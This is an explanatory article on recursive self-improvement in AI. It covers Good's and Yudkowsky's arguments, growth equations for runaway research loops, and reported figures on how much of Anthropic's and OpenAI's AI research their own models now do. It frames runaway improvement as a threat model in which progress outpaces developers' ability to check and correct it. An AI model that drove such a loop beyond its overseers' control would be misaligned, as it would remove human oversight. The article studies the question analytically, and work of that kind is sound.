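# Runaway recursive self-improvement in AI: the fear, and whether the feedback loops already exist

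## What recursive self-improvement means and where its loops can run

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. The idea dates from the early decades of computing and long remained a thought experiment. It became a practical question when companies began to use their own models to write code and run experiments for those models' successors. People who fear RSI expect each generation of AI to shorten the wait for the next, until progress moves too fast for developers or governments to check and correct it. Whether that can happen depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and by what route.

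### How an AI model comes about

The models behind today's chatbots are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. A program shows the model some text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. After a vast number of these steps, a second phase of training rewards the model for giving answers people prefer or completing tasks correctly.

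All this takes data and computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to make a model, inference compute to run it afterwards, and experimental compute to do the trial runs that show researchers which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs.

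A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text takes about one seven-hundredth as much training compute in 2026 as it did in 2019. Developers also run evaluations, which are sets of test tasks, to learn whether a change has helped. Any improvement loop depends on evaluations, because without a way to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, it would keep both.

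An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act, for example by running a program, reading the result and choosing what to do next. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents in AI companies now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

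### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, sketched the idea in a report of 1959. Once a machine is good enough, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, people can set it to designing an even better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The version that everyone quotes came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Step by step, it runs like this:

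1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who designed it, and can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can the one after it.
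5. There follows an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state the fourth step. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, with each new AI better at AI research than the one before it.

Good's argument is weakest between the fourth step and the fifth. Machines could keep improving forever and still stay under a ceiling, much as the series 1, 1.5, 1.75 keeps rising without passing 2. To get an explosion, Good needed a premise about the size of each improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one, the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in a designer's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the central open question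 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good thought the explosion would come "unquestionably", but Cunningham and colleagues name two reasons it might not happen even after machines take over the research. New ideas may get harder to find, or a scarce input may hold back the whole process however clever the machines become.

The abstract of Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The talk *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes both this claim and its condition.

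### Improving the capacity to improve

Good's machine builds a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", had in mind a tighter loop, in which the AI improves itself. His 2008 essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares two jobs a programmer might give an advanced AI. If the job is to write a chess program, the AI delivers the program and is itself unchanged. If the job is to find a better method for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself. It then has a better memory for every later job, including the next redesign. The LessWrong wiki's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry describes the idea as making improvements "on one's own ability of making self-improvements".

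Yudkowsky distinguished recursive self-improvement from ordinary human progress. Farming freed some people to become full-time inventors, and science gave them better methods, but inventors still thought with the brains evolution had given them.

Self-modification alone brings only limited improvement, and Yudkowsky gave two examples. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. An optimising compiler can process its own code and become perhaps 50% faster, but it still produces the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few rounds of useful revisions and then stopped improving.

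Another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explains the difference with money. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year has raised his income once, while someone who reinvests the payments in more bonds gets compound growth. The essay also proposes testing the strength of a loop by changing the output and seeing whether the rate of production changes. Chips help to make chips, because chip engineers use computers, but Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers ten-year-old machines would stretch the usual eighteen months between doublings by only a month or so. A commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such hardware. The guess may well have been wrong, but the test is good and applies directly to AI. One could take the models away from researchers, or give them much better ones, and see how much the pace of research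 changes.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at the time, thought recursion alone was not enough to show that growth would run away. Growth often feeds further growth in an economy, as when cheaper transport allows more specialisation, which leads to better transport, yet long stretches of accelerating growth are rare. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he observed that a loop of mutually encouraging factors need not accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs would stall, but claimed that such a process should either level off or accelerate sharply, with very little in between. Hanson answered that building a model in which something explodes is easy and gives little evidence about whether it will.

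Today's AI fits the 2008 picture only loosely. A language model cannot read through its own weights and revise them as a programmer revises code, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds no evidence that current models have full access to their own workings. Models mostly contribute as engineers do, by working on the next model from outside. The use of the term "RSI" has widened to match. Ord applies it to everything from a process in which humans still do nearly all the work to one in which they do none, and he includes cases where the gains quickly peter out. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for the far end of that range, where nobody needs to intervene, which is also called "full RSI".

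### Four separate claims

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean so many things that evidence for a modest claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a dramatic one. Cunningham and colleagues define four terms that people often confuse.

The first is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. Most technologies have one, and AI has had them for years. Ord mentions AI that found better procedures for training neural networks in 2016 and AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of such networks, in 2022. Accepting that such loops exist settles very little about whether self-improvement could run away.

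Automatability is the much stronger claim that AI can make technical improvements on its own, at least as good as those of human researchers and at the same cost. The claim is only about ability, so a company might still employ people to do research that machines could do, because organisations change slowly or because the law requires it.

"Runaway" improvement means self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. The condition about inputs is crucial because those inputs have been growing. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report, total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and their stock of chips was growing quickly too. Rapid progress under those conditions could come from the extra people and chips, so it is not by itself evidence of a runaway.

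Cunningham and colleagues use a mathematical definition of the fourth term, "intelligence explosion", in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord, who studies equations with that property, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, because something would interrupt the process first. Many writers use the term more loosely, to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less.

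These claims do not describe successive stages. AI could take over all AI research and progress could still slow down, if each discovery made the next one sufficiently harder. Progress could also start to accelerate while people still did part of the work, as long as their number did not have to grow. It can then speed up for a long time without anything going to infinity.

### Amplification and runaway

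A simple calculation shows why a feedback loop need not run away. Let one unit of improvement be a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which halves the training compute a developer needs for the same result. If researchers achieve one unit and then add nothing more, the better AI helps produce a further gain, which produces another. Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each unit yields in the next round.

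| Further gain per unit | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 | just under 2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 5.2 | 26 |

At 0.5, the total approaches two doublings, a fourfold gain in efficiency, however long the loop runs. At 1.0, every round adds one doubling, so efficiency grows exponentially. At 1.2, each round adds more than the last, and the tenth alone adds more than five doublings.

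A loop below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that researchers keep working and supply a fresh unit in every round. The 0.5 loop eventually turns each of their units into two, so progress runs at twice the pace it would have had without AI. At 0.9, each unit becomes ten. This is called amplification, because AI multiplies what people put in, and the pace eventually levels off. The early rounds of amplification and of a runaway look similar. The 0.9 loop produces 1, then 1.9, then 2.7, while the 1.2 loop produces 1, then 2.2, then 3.6. Both speed up, but only the 1.2 loop is a runaway. A year or two of faster progress therefore can't show which kind of loop is running without an estimate of the number itself.

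Yudkowsky compares recursive self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, so the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. If the number had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would push this number above 1, but nobody understands AI research well enough to make a similar calculation for it.

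The number can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already reaches half the speed its chips allow, AI can double that speed only once. The number may be above 1 while such gains last and fall below 1 when they run out.

### Loops inside AI development and loops through society

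Some feedback loops run entirely within AI development. In the most direct, AI agents do part of the research and engineering for their successors. An agent can also rewrite its own scaffold, prompts and tools, which changes its performance without changing the model's weights. And a model can write or grade training data for another model or for a later version of itself.

Other loops run outside the laboratory, through society. Capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to build more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual firms, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than those in research. People also publish text written by models, which developers collect from the web as training data. Models can also influence how people write and what they like,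 and people's writing and ratings then shape later models.

A company can record every step of a loop that runs inside it, and can stop the loop. A loop that runs through society is harder to measure, and no single person or organization can stop it, because it involves millions of people who make their own choices for many reasons unrelated to the loop.

A loop of either kind can change a system repeatedly without improving it. Zhang and colleagues use a classification whose lowest level is plain self-modification, as in computer viruses that keep rewriting their own code without becoming more effective. Systems at the level above improve at their task within a fixed method, and the paper places nearly all current AI there. Systems at the top level improve their ability to improve, and no deployed system has convincingly reached it. The paper also recalls John von Neumann's conjecture that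 machines below some critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while above that level the machines they build can grow more complex without limit.

Feedback loops can also make models worse in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that language models often do worse when they revise their own reasoning with no outside check on the answer. Models that train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. The loops that run through what people read and prefer are the least tied to capability. They could change the style and opinions of models, and of the people who use them, for years without making any model better at AI research.

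## The mathematics of a runaway loop

Most mathematical models of runaway self-improvement start from an equation about human researchers. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Applied to AI, it relates the efficiency of AI software, A, to the amount of research labour used to improve it, L.

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) stands for the productivity of a single researcher. The two exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

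The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working on the same problem at the same time try some of the same ideas and spend time coordinating, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. Economists call this stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, which economists call fishing out. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Dividing Jones's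 equation by A makes the effect of β easier to see, because the result is the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts this growth rate by about 29%. With any β above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. Jones suggested that technology had supplied them by supporting a growing population. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate.

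### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how many chips a company has and how much work its software gets out of each chip:

L = C × A

Here C is the compute that runs the automated researchers. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

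and, dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A now affects its own growth in two opposite ways. Doubling A doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. This acceleration sustains itself, because it needs no new chips and no human labour. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially.

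The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research effort, and it exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If research labour grows at a steady rate, A grows steadily too when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as labour. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore brings r doublings of A. Researchers can try to measure r before AI takes over the research by comparing past growth in human research effort with past growth in efficiency. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

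Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the idea with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. At first the chips can run only one of them, and it writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so r is about 0.63 and progress slows. If the successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Then r is about 1.7, and the doublings get closer and closer together, approaching a limit at eight months.

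Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, instead. The threshold is still 1, since 1+λ−β is above 1 exactly when λ is above β. But with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research effort are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1. Two papers can therefore give different values of "r" for the same process even if they use the same λ and β.

### A runaway can be slow

A runaway can take many years under these equations. In this example, λ is 0.6, the first doubling of A takes 12 months, and the chips stay the same.

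| β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings after 5 years | After 10 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 5.9 | 16 | 40 |

When r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 11.2 and the third 10.4. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many fit into 179 months, or just under 15 years. At that point, which mathematicians call a singularity, A becomes infinite. The growth looks unremarkable for a long time. After five years, A is less than one doubling ahead of plain exponential growth, and 24 of its first 40 doublings come between years 10 and 14.

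The row with r at 0.8 differs from the weak loops in the previous section, whose gains add up to a fixed total. In Jones's model, a fizzle keeps slowing but never stops, so A eventually passes any given level unless someone adds a ceiling to the model.

The speed of progress depends on more than r. Duplicated effort slows it by reducing what each extra researcher contributes. If r stays at 1.2 but there is no duplication (λ = 1, β = 0.83), the singularity comes after about nine years instead of fifteen. Doubling C by adding chips shortens every doubling time in the table by a factor of 1.5, which moves the fifteen-year singularity to just under ten. But it leaves r unchanged, so it cannot turn a fizzle into a runaway.

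The starting pace may matter most. Forethought considers what would happen if software were already doubling in a month when AI took over the research. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the singularity arrives within three months. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still becomes about thirty times better in under a year. The runaway in the table starts more slowly and doubles only once in its first year, so the fast start that fizzles is the bigger concern for anyone worried about how much AI could change in the next twelve months.

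### Solomonoff's and Moravec's early models

Computer scientists had worked out much of this decades before economists took an interest. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, published the first such model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years at the time, and he assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community. He then added artificial computer scientists to that community. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more of them, and they make computing cheaper still.

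The result depends on how much people spend. If one year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. He singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a radically new technology every so often, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought a hundredfold growth in research capacity within those 11 years was "very likely".

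In Ord's simpler version of the model, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. When the computers double in speed, the researchers think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This version has no duplicated effort and no fishing out, so in Jones's terms λ is 1, β is 0 and r is infinite, which is why it explodes so readily. Real chip-making, by contrast, has needed growing amounts of labour and capital to keep up its pace.

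*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, tests how far the explosion depends on generous assumptions. It first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computers get exponentially faster, as they had done for decades. If computers produce the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec judged the starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of adding to its effect, so he tried weaker ones. Growth was only exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge, but when speed rose with the square of knowledge, it again reached infinity in finite time.

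Four years later, Moravec returned to the boundary between those two cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He shows that if the rate of improvement equals x raised to any power above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time. With time measured in suitable units, a power of 2 puts the singularity at time 1, a power of 1.1 at time 10 and a power of 1.01 at time 100. Bringing the power closer to 1 delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. The fifteen-year runaway in the table has a power of 1.1.

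### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Moravec then tried x(1 + log x), a function that grows only slightly faster than x. It produced "vastly fast" growth but no singularity. When he squared the logarithm, the singularity returned.

Ord treats this finding as a reason to doubt an assumption in the recent economic models, that the rate of improvement is proportional to A raised to some power. Under that assumption, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity in finite time, with nothing in between. Economists chose the power law because it is convenient, not because anyone derived it from facts about AI research.

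If the rate of improvement is A × log A, growth is faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every moment. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth. The loop squares A in each period of a fixed length, so A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Exponential growth that doubled A each period would take it from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32. With squaring, the number of doublings per period also doubles each time, so the growth rate rises without limit.

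An exact test can determine whether A reaches infinity in finite time. The time A takes to reach a given level can be found by dividing the increase into small steps, dividing the size of each step by A's growth rate at that point, and adding up the results. If the total stays finite as the level rises without limit, A reaches infinity in finite time. This happens when the growth rate is A². With a growth rate of A × log A, the total grows without bound, though very slowly, so there is no singularity.

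Ord offers a story in which A × log A could be realistic. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another's work, then total progress is proportional to A × log A. Sandberg (2009) recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier made a similar argument about networks. Kurzweil thought that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value rises with the number of users times that logarithm. He also liked the formula because he found it implausible that a finite world could yield infinite information. Ord concedes that his own story is fragile, since a little duplicated effort or fishing out would spoil it. Faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite is a narrow special case when improvement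 is continuous, but it becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Generation time

All the equations so far assume that each tiny gain in A immediately helps produce the next one, but in AI development there is a delay. When researchers discover a better way to train models, it can't contribute to research through a better model until someone has trained that model. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

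The delay matters in AI development because each step can last months or years. A short delay would hardly matter. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, for example, the sound grows in steps because it has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough.

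If every cycle takes the same time, A can't reach infinity by any given date, because only a finite number of cycles have finished by then and each has added a finite amount. For example, if a loop continuously adds to A at a rate of A², A reaches infinity in a finite time. If the loop instead adds A² once per cycle, starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With one cycle a year, A grows more than three-millionfold in five years but is still finite.

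A singularity therefore requires shorter and shorter cycles, and they have to shorten fast enough. Ord proves that a loop made of discrete steps reaches a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the cycles, added up forever, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time.
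- A rises above every finite level if the cycles go on forever.

The proof is short. If the cycle lengths have an infinite sum, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If A has an upper bound, even infinitely many cycles cannot take it past that bound. If the sum is finite and A has no upper bound, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then.

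A singularity requires both conditions. Suppose that successive cycles take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. Their total grows without limit, so the loop has no singularity, even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, which makes A grow faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. Now suppose the cycles shorten very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, and A gains only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. The total time is now finite but the gains still add up without limit, so A reaches infinity in finite time. However large the gains, the curve of A cannot turn vertical unless the cycle times shrink towards zero.

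Doubling time is not a substitute for generation time here. If three-month cycles multiply A by 2, then by 4, then by 8, and so on, A is doubling about every 11 days by the eighth cycle, and after two years it has grown 69-billion-fold. The doubling time approaches zero, but each cycle still takes three months, so there is no singularity.

### When cycles cannot get any shorter

Forethought describes how one part of the AI development cycle, the training run, might get much shorter. If better algorithms made training thirty times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Repeating this would bring training times down towards zero. Ord considers it highly unlikely that this could continue without end, and expects training times to reach some minimum. Some loops are much slower. Designing a successor to the machines that print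 today's most advanced chips, for example, would take decades. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so repeated improvements to it should soon stop helping.

Suppose a company trains each new generation of its AI to be twice as efficient as the last. The first run takes two months, and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum run length, infinitely many generations would fit into 20 months. If no run can take less than a week, the runs reach that length after about 18 months and 21 doublings. From then on A doubles once a week, so it grows exponentially again and there is no singularity.

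Growth could still be very fast. One doubling a week would multiply A by more than four quadrillion in a year, though some other limit would surely intervene well before then. Even with a minimum of a month per doubling, A would grow 4,096-fold in a year, whereas the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 took seven years. Whether a curve ever turns vertical is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the growth would be. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack ten years of ordinary progress into each year.

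He expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles shorten from human speed towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. Only the phase of shortening cycles is a runaway in the strict sense. This sequence assumes that each cycle improves A by the same proportion. If that proportion kept growing, progress could keep accelerating after the cycles reached their minimum length, though still without becoming infinite.

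### What the models leave out

In Jones's equation applied to AI, A measures how much research a chip can do, which is not the same as intelligence. Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of automated researchers grows without any of them becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

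Tadepalli sees the same simplification as a reason to expect less. If efficiency is all that counts, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own model therefore also requires AI to master a growing share of research tasks. The two views can be reconciled. Ord's lower bound makes sense if AI can already do every part of the research as well as people can, as the equation L = C × A assumes. Until then, extra copies of an AI that lacks a necessary skill may add very little.

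Measuring intelligence directly would raise a different problem, since it has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Whether AI progress counts as "faster than exponential" can likewise depend on the scale. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

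On some scales, though, an infinite score does not require unlimited ability. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A machine that never fails has an infinite score, but its success rate is only 100%. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks, is a similar measure. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The model could still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples.

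The models also ignore physical limits. For a fixed stock of chips, there must be some best possible software, and r has to fall towards zero as software gets close to it, however high r was at the start. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the first AI that can do all AI research, since human-level ability is just what evolution happened to reach. Ord lists several limits that might come sooner than this one, such as the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of compute, or a shortage of data on skills that nobody has written down. An explosion could therefore occur and still stop well short of anything like perfect intelligence.

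Equations that end in infinity can still be useful up to the point where they fail. Sandberg compares them to theories of gravity, which physicists trust even though the mathematics breaks down in places, and suggests judging a growth model by how well it fits the past and present. World population, for example, long fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The economist Michael Kremer attributed this to a feedback loop in which more people meant more inventions, which could support more people. The loop accelerated for centuries but weakened well before the predicted date, and since about 1970 population has grown more slowly than the curve predicts.

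Even a precise measurement of r today would not show whether growth will end in a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That would be faster than exponential, and in a power-law model it would point to a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite. Ord shows that no series of measurements can rule out either outcome, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. An r above 1 today is evidence for a runaway, but it is more informative alongside the trend in r and the length of each cycle, or generation time. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

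## How AI systems help to build their successors

The simplest equations for a runaway loop assume that AI does all the research. No company has reached that point, but the leading ones now give a large part of the work to their own models, and some publish figures on how much. The meaning of those figures depends on which part of the work AI does. Researchers choose a question and think of an idea that might answer it. They write code to test the idea, run the experiment and interpret the result. If the idea works, the company may use it to train its next large model, which it evaluates before release. AI contributes most in the middle of this sequence and least at the beginning and end.

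Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI. Both companies sell the models whose usefulness they report, and both decide what to publish. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

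### How large a share AI does

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. The change is in how much work AI does.

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). By the company's count, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the share in March at 1%. It describes this as work that AI completes autonomously under high-level human supervision, which is easy to misread as work without people. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work, which according to ABC News means that Claude can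 do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises.

The 26% is the share of work at AL4 on a scale that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5 and that more than 90% of it was at the level of collaboration or above. In most of the company's research, then, people and Claude share the task.

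To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 378 narrow types and some broader ones. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because Anthropic's product graded its own contribution, the exact level of 26% is less trustworthy than the rise. Any steady bias would affect the early months as well as the late ones, so the trend could still be right.

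OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures measure input rather than output, and eight hours of an agent running may produce far more than a person's workday or nothing useful.

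OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

Other companies have published less. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task", but the statement gives no figures. Elon Musk said in March 2026, also without giving figures, that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models.

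### Writing code

Coding is the stage that has changed most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure probably understates how much Claude writes compared with people, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes files that ordinary software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code.

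How often people have to step in is a better guide to the division of labour than the share of lines AI writes, which doesn't measure how much the lines matter or include the work of deciding what the code should do. To track this, Anthropic has a Claude model judge sessions in which staff use Claude Code. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

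One of these problems began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

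At OpenAI, an AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to agents and found that success rates rose between January and July 2026. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic would not count a session that needed correction as a success, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable. OpenAI's classifier also left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine, and those may well be the messier ones.

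Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the project did not save Anthropic four years of research time. It made the company's systems more reliable, but it is hard to say how much that helps in building the next model.

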